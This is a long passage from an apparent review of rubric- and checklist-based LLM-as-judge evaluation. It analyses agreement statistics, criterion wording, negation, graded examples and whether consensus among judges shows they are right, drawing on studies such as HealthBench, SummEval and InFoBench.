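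A second problem is harder to correct. The coefficients for the checklist appear to describe single yes-or-no verdicts, while those for G-Eval describe ratings of a whole quality. Suppose a checklist has two questions, and 95% of summaries meet the first while only 5% meet the second. Two judges who answered at random at those rates, without reading anything, would agree on 90.5% of their verdicts. Over both questions together, half of the verdicts are "yes", so kappa counts 50% agreement as chance:

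$$\kappa = \frac{0.905 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.81$$

The two judges' answers reflect only which question is hard, not differences between the summaries. If Lee and colleagues pooled verdicts across questions, some of the 0.76 agreement for relevance may come from question difficulty. That would help explain why such a large gain in agreement brought the scores no closer to human ratings. Computing an agreement coefficient for each question, or comparing the judges' total scores, would show whether this happened.

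The same paper's human comparisons are more reassuring, though small. Three people applied the checklists to 20 summaries. Their scores correlated about as closely with those of three large judge models (0.72 to 0.73) as with the dataset's original human ratings (0.69), which used a different method.

### Later tests of checklists for judges

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested the rating method under more favorable conditions, by having judges explain their reasoning before giving a rating or preference and repeat each evaluation ten times. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways. One used TICK's prompt without its examples, which the original paper didn't specify. Eight judges then used the checklists on two tasks, choosing the better of two answers and rating single answers from 1 to 5.

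Checklists helped more when judges chose between two answers. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, although small models gained only slightly from having one. The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a judge's repeated evaluations had been inconsistent. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.

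For ratings, using a checklist made no significant difference in any of the 48 cases. For every judge, the best and worst settings both used a checklist, so a poorly chosen checklist was worse than none. No single method of writing checklists was consistently best. TICK's prompt, for example, was the best of the six for three judges when comparing pairs, but the worst for one judge when giving ratings.

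The standard for the rating task was the average of InFoBench's 1-to-5 ratings, on which the three experts had reached a kappa of only 0.28. These ratings are noisy, so a judge with a good checklist may fail to match them. Furuhashi and colleagues examined criteria that had moved one small judge's scores away from the human ratings. They considered over 85% of these criteria usable, and most of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written. Either the raters applied their own criteria inconsistently, or an overall rating includes things that the criteria don't, but the data can't show which.

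Dhole's comparison of broad and specific criteria, described earlier, also compares judging with and without a rubric. Qwen models of several sizes either marked one criterion at a time, with Dhole adding up the points, or gave each answer a single score without a rubric. They picked out the good answer most often with question-specific criteria, but they also did so more often with HealthBench's 37 shared criteria than with a single score. Dhole doesn't make the same claim for the five broad headings.

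Physicians wrote the good answers, while many of the bad ones were probably off-topic, which favours question-specific criteria. An answer about diabetes will fail a criterion that requires the warning signs of a head injury, however well written it is. The physicians' answers averaged only 0.37 on the question-specific rubrics, but that was enough to outscore an answer to the wrong question.

### Splitting up the answer instead

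A checklist divides the standard of quality into parts, but graders can also divide the answer. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing the answer helps. They used 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, each answered separately by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians, in two groups of three, judged whether the answers were correct, were relevant to the question and communicated risks.

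In the coarse design, the physicians rated the whole answer on a five-point scale of agreement. In the fine-grained design, they used the same scale to rate up to six sampled sentences, reading each in context. The researchers collapsed the five points to three. They also combined the sentence ratings into a two-point rating of the whole answer, in which one incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect, one relevant sentence made it relevant, and one sentence about risks meant that it covered risks. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however often graders use each category.

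| Quality | Whole answer | Sentences, three-point | Sentences, two-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Judging individual sentences improved agreement on correctness but greatly reduced it on relevance. This makes sense, because a physician can check a claim about a dose by itself, but whether a sentence of background is relevant depends on what the patient asked and what the rest of the answer covers. For risks, the size of the gain depends on the scale, so Bologna and colleagues drew no conclusion.

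Much of that dependence comes from the coefficient. With three categories, a Randolph's kappa of 0.43 means the physicians agreed 62% of the time (0.43 × ⅔ + ⅓). With two categories, a kappa of 0.27 means they agreed 63.5% of the time (0.27 × ½ + ½). They agreed about equally often on both scales, but the assumed level of chance agreement rose from a third to a half.

The result for correctness has a related weakness. With the fine-grained design, the three sources had average correctness scores of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.99, or about 0.97 overall. If about 97% of answers were marked correct, two physicians who each marked 97% as correct at random would agree 94% of the time. The reported Randolph's kappa of 0.88 also corresponds to 94% agreement. Cohen's kappa would treat nearly all of this agreement as chance, whereas Randolph's does not. The physicians may have agreed so often because they rarely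 found errors, and the figures don't establish that they would find the same ones.

The choice of design also changed the ranking. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graders judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that length misled the graders, since physicians' answers averaged about 106 tokens (word fragments), against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. That is plausible, but graders who see the whole answer may also reasonably mark it down for omitting something the patient needed to know, even if every sentence is true.

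The fine-grained instructions helped GPT-4o, acting as the judge, less than they helped the physicians. With a three-point scale, the instructions increased GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks but reduced it on relevance. With a two-point scale, they reduced agreement on all three qualities. Even so, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as much as the physicians agreed with one another.

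The physicians took 460 seconds to judge an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 239 seconds to judge it as a whole. They found judging sentences harder, but their confidence did not differ. Judging three sentences gave nearly the same results as judging six, with a rank correlation above 0.8, so a study could save most of the extra time by judging only a sample of sentences.

### What a criterion settles in advance

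A grader who gives an overall score has to decide what matters, how much each thing matters, and whether the answer has it. A grader with a checklist makes only the last decision. Many disagreements about overall scores are about the first two, as when one physician cares most about safety and another about clear explanation. Both can still agree that an answer names the warning signs. The same formula then combines each grader's verdicts, and totaling many verdicts reduces the effect of occasional mistakes.

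The graders may still disagree about what matters, but whoever wrote the checklist has decided that for them. Suppose the answer to the warfarin user had also told her to stop taking warfarin for good. None of the four criteria covers this, so careful graders would all still give the answer 3 points. Most graders asked for an overall score would lower it, though they might disagree about how much.

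Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this. Among poor summaries, the checklist scores tracked human fluency ratings less well than G-Eval's scores did. The checklist followed SummEval's definition of fluency, which is the absence of errors in grammar, capitalization and formatting, but the people who rated the summaries seem to have cared more about readability.

Checklists suit requirements that the prompt states and a grader can check in the answer, such as ten one-sentence reviews. They also suit specific facts that an expert can name beforehand, including risks that an answer should mention. A grader may not notice that a warning is missing unless a criterion reminds them to look for it. Bologna and colleagues suggest risk checklists for this reason, though they didn't test one. For coherence and fluency, there is good evidence from summaries that checklists help judges that give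 poor overall ratings, but little evidence that they help judges that already give decent ones.

For relevance, the evidence counts against checklists. Physicians disagreed when they graded an answer in parts, and dividing the standard into separate questions made judges agree with each other without bringing their ratings closer to people's. The same is likely true of other qualities that depend on how the parts of an answer fit together, which may be why surgical examiners prefer a global rating. Checklists are also poor at distinguishing bad answers from worse ones. On Topical-Chat, poor replies failed nearly all the criteria for groundedness (use of the supplied facts), so their scores bunched at the bottom, while G-Eval's graded ratings could still distinguish them. Long answers are difficult too, because a single yes or no has to cover a reply that is coherent for two pages and confused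 on the third.

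## Which features of a criterion change how consistently it is judged?

Judges are most consistent when a criterion contains one requirement and makes clear what would satisfy it. Providing graded examples and showing the judge one criterion at a time usually help, but the same edit can make one judge more consistent and another less consistent. Most studies change several features at once, and some of the largest reported differences come partly from how the researchers measured agreement.

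### The number of levels

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), model judges agreed less with experts when criteria could be marked "partially satisfied" as well as satisfied or not satisfied. The benchmark tests deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. People wrote its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. Nine experts and three model judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded 303 reports. Macro F1 between judges and experts was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

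The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. But the judges never answered a yes-or-no question. They graded on three levels, and the researchers then counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The same verdicts can therefore produce both results, as in this invented set of 100:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
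|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: satisfied | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Expert: partially | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Expert: not satisfied | 4 | 7 | 19 |

The F1 scores for the three verdicts are 0.74, 0.24 and 0.64, which average 0.54. Merging the lower two, "partially" and "not satisfied", raises the average to 0.74, and both remaining verdicts score 0.74. The merge removes the 13 of 39 disagreements that were between those two verdicts, and it takes the middle verdict's low score out of the average. A high macro F1 is also harder to reach with three classes, since random guessing on equally common verdicts gets about 0.33, compared with 0.50 for two.

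The experts and judges probably found the middle level hard to apply consistently. This experiment can't show whether judges do better when asked a yes-or-no question from the start. Merging the levels lowered the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 points but left their order unchanged.

A smaller test by Rao and Callison-Burch shows how the choice of measure affects the comparison between yes-or-no criteria and criteria with ordered levels. They had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and compared its verdicts with labels generated by a language model. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. One of these, naturalness, had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64) because the kappa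 for ordered levels gives credit for near misses. Because only one criterion was yes-or-no, the test can't separate the effect of that format from the effect of judging factual accuracy.

### Examples and added context

Many of Sharma and colleagues' criteria include short examples in parentheses, such as a relevant study or policy. To test their effect, the researchers had a language model delete the examples and leave the rest of the wording alone. The original criteria gave better agreement with experts, by 1.2 to 2.8 points of macro F1 with two verdicts and 2.5 to 3.6 points with three. (The paper's text gives somewhat different ranges from its own table.)

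A second edit did far more harm. A model rewrote each criterion as one sentence of about 100 words, adding definitions, examples and any information it judged to be missing. With two possible verdicts, macro F1 fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. The experts' verdicts apparently still came from the original criteria, so the judge was probably applying different requirements from the experts. For example, if the original asks for a treatment's side effects and the rewrite lists six, a report that names two could pass with the expert and fail with the judge. The result is a strong reason not to add requirements, but weaker evidence about the effect of length itself.

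Huynh and colleagues gave extra material only to the judge, which often improved agreement. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges on student essays from three prompts and on the expert-graded answers from InFoBench. The first essay prompt asked for an argument, and the other two asked for a response to a passage. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a second dataset supplied separate scores for qualities such as organization and word choice, 13 in all across the three prompts.

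Each judge scored the separate qualities in three ways: all in one call, in separate calls, and in separate calls with an edited rubric. For essays, the edited rubric added three graded examples (high, medium and low) and some of the context given to the original raters, such as the instruction to score an unfinished essay on what the student had completed. Human scores always came from the original rubrics. The table shows Kendall's tau between judge and human scores for the cases where the two judges differed most, and for InFoBench.

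| Task and criterion | GPT-4o: one call | GPT-4o: separate | GPT-4o: edited | Llama: one call | Llama: separate | Llama: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, organization | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Essay 1, word choice | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Essay 1, sentence fluency | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Essay 4, content | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
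| Essay 6, content | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| InFoBench | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The last two conditions both use separate calls, so comparing them shows the joint effect of the examples and context, but not the effect of either alone. GPT-4o improved significantly on all 13 essay qualities. Llama improved significantly on two, did not change significantly on eight, and got significantly worse on three (the first three rows of the table). Testing on GPT-4o alone would have made the edit seem safe to use by default.

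The graded essays may have helped GPT-4o because they showed how people had used the scale, whereas Sharma and colleagues' elaborations only described quality in more words. Adding examples made no significant difference for either judge on InFoBench, where the examples came from other instructions and answered different yes-or-no questions.

Giving a model more examples does not always improve its agreement with people. For the overall essay scores, Huynh and colleagues cut the number of examples from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o then agreed less with people on two essay prompts and more on the third, while Llama's agreement changed significantly only on the third, where it improved. Only the examples for the first two prompts came with explanations of their scores, which might account for the difference.

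Rao and Callison-Burch found that graded examples had similarly uneven effects. On 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, showing Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. In single runs on the chatbot data without the examples, GPT-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points and Gemini lost 0.6, but Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.1.

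### One call or several

Grading each criterion in a separate call stops a judge's impression of one from affecting the next. Huynh and colleagues compared this with grading 13 essay qualities in one call. Llama 3.1 70B did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of the qualities and significantly worse on none, while GPT-4o did significantly better on six and significantly worse on four. For the two prompts about a passage, GPT-4o graded content better in one call, and Llama graded it better in separate calls.

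The effect on InFoBench was much larger. In a single call, both judges leaned heavily towards "yes", and their tau with human verdicts fell to about 0.17. Their agreement with each other was 0.19, compared with 0.67 with separate calls.

Huynh and colleagues also noticed that, in the two prompts about a passage, tau fell and then rose again down the list of criteria. Most of the dip probably comes from the difficulty of judging language, the third criterion, rather than from its position, because language also had the lowest tau in separate calls, where there was no list.

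Separate calls can also hide information that the judge needs. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry data, one criterion gives credit for fully explaining the link between potential energy and ionization energy, and the next for partially explaining it. Human graders marked the first, worth about two points, as met for 42% of students, and the second, worth about one point, for 17%. These figures suggest that the graders treated the two criteria as alternatives.

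A judge that sees only "partially explains" can't know that the criterion excludes full explanations, and could reasonably mark a full explanation as met. Gemini agreed with the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers, with a kappa of −0.39. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the result to the judge giving partial credit too freely. That may contribute, but the missing context would produce the same pattern. In another question, kappa was 0.11 for the partial explanation and 0.55 for the full one. A single criterion with three levels would avoid the problem, as would the wording "explains partially but not fully".

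### Complex rubrics and strict totals

Huynh and colleagues suggest that complicated rubrics reduce agreement. On the first essay prompt, the rubric for the overall score combines several elements on a six-point scale. GPT-4o matched people better on four of the five separate qualities than on this overall score, even when it marked the qualities in one call. On the other two prompts, which had simpler rubrics, it matched people better on the overall score than on most of the separate qualities.

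Llama's results don't fit this explanation, because its overall score did better than every quality marked in one call on all three prompts. The comparisons also used different human scores, because different people rated overall quality and the separate qualities. Three essay prompts and one supporting judge are weak evidence for a general effect of complexity.

They also suspect that their method of combining criteria lowered agreement. They ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as well on every quality and higher on at least one, a rule known as Pareto dominance. An essay with four 5s and a 3 therefore doesn't rank above one with five 4s, because it scores lower on one quality. On the first prompt, GPT-4o's scores on individual qualities had a tau of 0.36 to 0.50 with people's scores, but the combined ranking had a tau of only 0.28 with people's overall scores.

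The rule is probably stricter for judges than for human raters. Human raters gave whole numbers, which often tie, and a tie still allows one essay to dominate another. The judges' scores were averages weighted by the probability of each number, so a difference as small as 3.98 against 4.01 on one quality would block a comparison. The separate and overall rubrics also differed in content. For example, the separate qualities for the first prompt included spelling and punctuation, which its overall rubric told raters to ignore.

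On InFoBench, even separate yes-or-no verdicts matched people less closely than overall ratings did, with a tau of 0.46 against 0.54 for GPT-4o. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this is because the share of "yes" answers ignores the importance of each question. But if the calculation used individual verdicts, as the paper's description of it implies, the measure itself accounts for some of the gap. When people say "yes" to a share *p* of the questions and the judge's scores never tie, tau-b cannot exceed

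$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

Even if a judge scores every "yes" above every "no", with no tied scores, its Kendall's tau-b with people's yes/no answers can reach only 0.71 when people say "yes" half the time and 0.57 when they say it 80% of the time. The limit is higher for overall ratings because they have more levels.

### Compound wording

Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, revised a checklist after seeing where LLM judges and human experts disagreed. Its 21 yes-or-no items cover how well a study reports methods for grouping people by how they change over time. Five LLM judges applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that the experts had already marked. Their average agreement with the experts ranged from about 10% on one item to nearly 100% on others.

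One item asked whether a study reported the number of people in each group for all the models tested. Judges often answered "yes" after finding the numbers for one or two models, while the experts answered "no" if any were missing. The revised checklist has separate items for the final model and for all models. Another item asked whether the study included information about the distribution of its variables. Judges accepted basic descriptive statistics, but the experts wanted evidence about the statistical assumptions, so the new wording names suitable tests.

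After the revision, Fleiss' kappa across the five judges and the human marks rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Two-thirds of the pairs it compares are pairs of judges, so the rise could come largely from judges agreeing more with each other. But each judge's kappa with the human marks also rose, by 0.09 to 0.21.

Better wording explains only some of the improvement in agreement. The researchers also deleted four troublesome items, including the one with the 10% match. That item required plots for every model, but the judges had said "yes" after finding any plot. Deleting it raises average agreement without making any other item clearer, and the checklist no longer covers those plots. The researchers also converted the old human marks to fit the new items, and measured the improvement on the same 38 studies they had used to find the problems.

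The revised checklist had encouraging kappas of 0.60 and 0.61 on studies of two other topics, but there are no figures for the original checklist to compare them with. The revision also didn't always improve total scores. GPT-5 mini had the largest gain in kappa on the original studies, from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking of the studies and the human ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

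### Negation

Negation adds a step at which a judge could assess the answer correctly but return the opposite verdict. If an answer recommends ibuprofen, a judge applying the reworded warfarin criterion, "does not recommend a painkiller that increases bleeding", has to find the recommendation, recognize it as a fault, and then return "not met" because the criterion requires its absence. With the original wording, "recommends a painkiller that increases bleeding", the judge only has to decide whether the recommendation is there.

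Criteria that describe a fault can mislead a judge because "met" sounds like praise. The default prompt in Rao and Callison-Burch's software labels each criterion as describing something desirable or undesirable, but includes the instruction to mark either kind "met" only if the thing described is present. If the criterion describes an error, an answer that mentions the error only to warn against it counts as "not met".

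One inverted verdict can greatly change a score. In the warfarin example, reversing the verdict on ibuprofen raises the net-points score from 0.30 to 0.70. A reader of the judge's explanation can spot the contradiction, but a program that only adds up verdicts will miss it. If a judge regularly inverts its verdicts on a criterion, kappa for that criterion should be negative, so checking each criterion separately can reveal a problem that does not show up in the overall kappa.

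### Subjective wording and weights

Words like "adequate" and "appropriate" let each grader set their own threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges of research reports suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differing thresholds. The two judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of those, Gemini accepted what Claude rejected. A clearer threshold might resolve some of these cases, though a lenient judge can also be lenient about plain facts.

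Subjective-sounding wording only roughly predicts where judges will disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords and found that judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as assessing strengths and limitations, compared with 21.5% overall. But they disagreed on only 14.3% of verdicts about depth, which also sounds subjective. They disagreed most often, 36.7% of the time, on criteria with quantities, which sound objective, although that figure comes from just 30 verdicts.

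Rewording the judge's instructions also has limits when people don't share a standard. On InFoBench's overall ratings, the tau between GPT-4o's scores and the average human score was 0.79 when all three experts gave the same rating and 0.22 when all three gave different ones.

The research reports give only limited support to the idea that more important criteria are easier to judge because their writers have reason to word them carefully. Kappa between the two judges was 0.48 for nice-to-have details, 0.57 for supporting points and 0.53 for core findings. These figures measure how far the judges agreed with each other, not whether they agreed with people.

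The pattern also depends on which system wrote the reports. For Gemini Deep Research, the highest-scoring of the three, kappa fell from 0.42 on the least important criteria to 0.31 on the most important, even though raw agreement rose slightly. This could be the kappa paradox again, if both judges marked most core criteria as met. Sharma and colleagues did compare judges with experts, and found fewer mismatches on mandatory criteria than on optional ones. Their judges could see the weights, so either the wording of the mandatory criteria or the weights themselves may have reduced the mismatches.

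### Rewriting one criterion

Consider an invented rubric for a parent who asks what to do about a child's fever but doesn't give the child's age. One criterion, worth 6 points, says that the answer "gives appropriate advice for the child's age and doesn't overlook anything dangerous". It combines two requirements, one of them negated, and "appropriate" and "dangerous" are left for the judge to interpret. Three criteria could replace it:

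| New criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs medical help the same day | +3 |
| Names at least two signs that need urgent care at any age (e.g. trouble breathing, a stiff neck, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure) | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin for the child | −4 |

Splitting the criterion shows which part an answer missed and reduces the effect of a single judging mistake on the score. Suppose the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time. One verdict worth 6 points has a standard error of 6 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 1.8 points. Two independent verdicts worth 3 points each have a combined standard error of about 1.3. The benefit shrinks if one misreading of the answer causes both mistakes. The split also triples the number of calls to the judge. An answer that lists the urgent signs but says nothing about young babies now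 earns half the points, whereas a strict judge would have given it none under the original criterion. An author who considers that omission unacceptable has to give the first criterion more weight.

Replacing "appropriate" with a stated age and temperature gives the judge something definite to look for. But a good answer that asks for the child's age before giving any advice would fail the first criterion. Adding "or asks for the child's age first" would make the criterion fairer but again give the judge two things to check.

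The examples of urgent signs show the judge what kind of sign counts. Sharma and colleagues told their judges that such lists are correct but not exhaustive, and the same note would help here, so that the judge also accepts an unlisted sign such as a seizure. "At least two" replaces a vague demand for completeness with a count, but the cutoff is arbitrary. It gives full credit to an answer that lists two signs without explanation and none to an answer that explains one sign very clearly.

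The aspirin criterion describes the fault directly, so the judge has no negation to reverse. But it covers much less than "anything dangerous". An answer that tells the parent to put the child in an ice bath would lose no points unless another criterion covered it.

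## Does agreement among judges show that they are right?

Agreement shows only that judges apply a criterion in the same way, which may not be the way people apply it. Judges can agree as much on a misreading as on the correct reading, so checking whether they are right requires an outside standard, usually human verdicts.

### One reading for everyone

Suppose the physician who wrote the warfarin criterion "names warning signs to watch for" wanted at least two signs. Among 100 answers, 40 name two or more, 40 name exactly one and 20 name none. Three of five judges accept a single sign and the other two don't. Two judges picked at random then agree on 76% of the answers, and alpha is 0.48.

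An editor notices the dispute and rewrites the criterion as "names at least one warning sign". If all five judges follow the new wording, alpha rises to 1. But the panel's majority verdict stays the same on every answer and still matches the physician's on only 60. The average judge's matches fall from 76 to 60, because two judges have given up the physician's reading. Writing "at least two" would have raised alpha just as much and made every verdict match the physician's, but the editor can't tell from the judges' verdicts alone which wording to choose.

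Han and Kim tested this kind of repair on real data. Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into separate criteria but left HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria unchanged. Five judges applied the criteria to a fifth of the data. Claude then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of the criteria for each quality and never more than five. Some rewrites also included examples that the judges had unanimously passed or failed. None of these steps used human labels.

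As a control, Claude rewrote an equal number of other criteria under the same instructions. The researchers chose their tests in advance and counted a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The judges scored news summaries from SummEval, physician-graded HealthBench cases, and Topical-Chat replies with human ratings from the USR dataset.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original rubric | Alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original |
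|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The last column shows Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR. The drop on HealthBench is not significant after correction for the nine tests (p = 0.155).

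On SummEval, disagreement between judges was a good guide to which criteria needed clearer wording. Rewriting the criteria they disagreed on raised alpha, while rewriting others barely changed it. The judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change, although the interval runs from a loss of nearly 0.04 to a gain of about 0.02.

The comparison with the original rubric also includes the effect of splitting it up, which by itself lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480. Compared with the split rubric, rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha by 0.090 and tau by 0.014, while rewriting the control criteria raised alpha by only 0.016 but tau by 0.036. The rewrites may have slightly improved agreement with people, but apparently more where the judges had not been in dispute. On the other two datasets, agreement with people was also lower after the disputed edits than after the control edits.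 The intervals for all three differences include zero, so this is only a hint that clearing up disputes can commit judges to the wrong reading.

The HealthBench result is weak evidence about whether such rewriting works, because the edits affected only 5 of the 34 criteria and 120 of the 799 cases. If disagreement on those 120 cases was typical, the edits would have had to remove roughly half of it to raise alpha by 0.05 over all the cases. The five rewrites also included no examples.

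Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and might read Claude's wording in the same way. The other two were small models from OpenAI and Google. On a subset of SummEval, average kappa rose more among the panel's three small judges, one from each company (0.578 to 0.654), than among the three Claude judges (0.707 to 0.757). One small Claude model is in both groups, so the groups aren't independent, but the gain doesn't seem to be confined to Claude models. Judges from different companies can still make the same mistake. In preliminary checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions, even though the criterion forbids them.

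### A consensus that people only partly share

Low agreement between judges and people could mean only that both are inconsistent. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement within each group as well as between them. Three people and five judges scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They used broad criteria with two or three levels, not a checklist for each question. The first three columns below show average correlations between pairs of graders, and the fourth is calculated from them.

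| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

The last column applies a standard correction for noise:

$$\frac{r_{\text{judge–person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{judge–judge}} \times r_{\text{person–person}}}}$$

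This measure estimates how closely the judges' common standard would correlate with the people's if averaging removed every grader's individual quirks. A value of 1 would mean that both groups had the same standard but applied it inconsistently. The estimate assumes that quirks are independent within each group. On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with one another as well as people did, but their common standard had an estimated correlation of only 0.58 with the human one. Someone who looked only at agreement between judges could have concluded that they were as reliable as human raters.

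Judges agreed most closely with people on task quality. Of the three qualities, Mukherjee and colleagues count only this one as objective, because it concerns requirements that a grader can verify. They conclude that agreement among judges is safer to rely on when answers can be checked. That is plausible, but it rests on one quality, and whether an answer contains invented facts is also a largely objective question. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person correlations also differed greatly by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali and 0.005 in Telugu.

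The choice of human standard can hide the gap between judges and people. When the researchers compared judges with the average of three people's scores instead of one person's, the correlation on task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which is higher than the 0.474 between two people. It rose because the average is less noisy than one person's scores, not because the judges had improved. For a fair comparison, the researchers held out one person and compared both that person's scores and the judges' scores with the average of the other two people's.

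The same method shows what a larger panel adds. The paper reports angles, but the table gives correlations, since the cosine of the angle is the correlation for a single quality. The values are approximate because the published angles are averages, and the value for an unlimited panel is an extrapolation.

| Quality | One judge | Five judges, averaged | Unlimited similar judges | One held-out person |
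|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging the scores of five judges closes most of the gap between a single judge and one person, a better result than the paper's emphasis on the remaining gap suggests. But adding more judges soon stops helping, and comparing a panel with one person favours the panel, because averaging several people's scores would also reduce noise. Adding judges of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the standard they share but doesn't change that standard.

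On a second benchmark, which covers health advice, people gave weight to affordability, emotional reassurance and vulnerability, while judges rewarded medical completeness. The paper can't compare judges with individual people on this benchmark because the dataset merges 15 annotators' labels into one set.

Judges can agree on a score while missing a fact that anyone could check. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investment pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China, a type of business the government had banned in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus gave the pitch 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10 and praised its presentation. The researchers then prompted the judges to write down relevant knowledge before scoring. Claude identified the ban and lowered its score to 6.5, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. This disagreement was more useful than the earlier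 agreement because it pointed to a fault that both judges had missed.

### How much agreement comes from the rubric itself

Song and colleagues had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores on individual answers correlated at only 0.72. Averaging over 100 tasks removes many errors, and the models were easy to tell apart, with mean scores from 1.2 to 7.8.

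In a smaller test on two models' answers, the average correlation between judges was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric. It rose to 0.62 when all judges used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own detailed criteria. Because the increase of 0.38 is 62% of the final correlation, Song and colleagues conclude that rubric structure accounts for that share of the agreement and that much of the agreement is an illusion.

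The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that judges with different rubrics are assessing different things, so their agreement becomes meaningful when they share a rubric. Their agreement still doesn't show that the rubric is a good one.

The claim that agreement fell because judges stopped relying on surface features has a similar problem. When Song and colleagues had each judge write down relevant knowledge and devise its own rubric from it, the average correlation fell by 0.14 on one model's answers and 0.22 on the other's. Differences between the judges' rubrics could explain part of that fall. The results by subject are also hard to reconcile with the overall fall of 0.18 at the same sampling setting, because they range from a fall of only 0.06 in literature to a rise of 0.27 in academic writing. The study has no human scores, so it can't show which method was more accurate.

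Judges could even agree without using the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, graded HealthBench answers from four other models. Depending on the answering model, the classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for "met" and "not met") of 0.80 to 0.88, where always guessing the more common verdict gives 0.50. Raw accuracy would be misleading here, because for one model the classifier got 82.6% right, while always guessing the more common verdict got 89.4%. The exact values may be unreliable, since the paper's cross-validation and held-out results are identical to three decimals in all 20 rows.

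Differences in difficulty between criteria could make verdicts this predictable even if the judge took the answers into account. If half the criteria are each met by 90% of answers and the other half by 10%, a classifier that can tell the two kinds apart will correctly predict 90% of a perfect judge's verdicts. Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench also varied with the criterion. Training the same classifier on human verdicts for the same answers would be a fairer test, since it would show whether the judge is more predictable than people.

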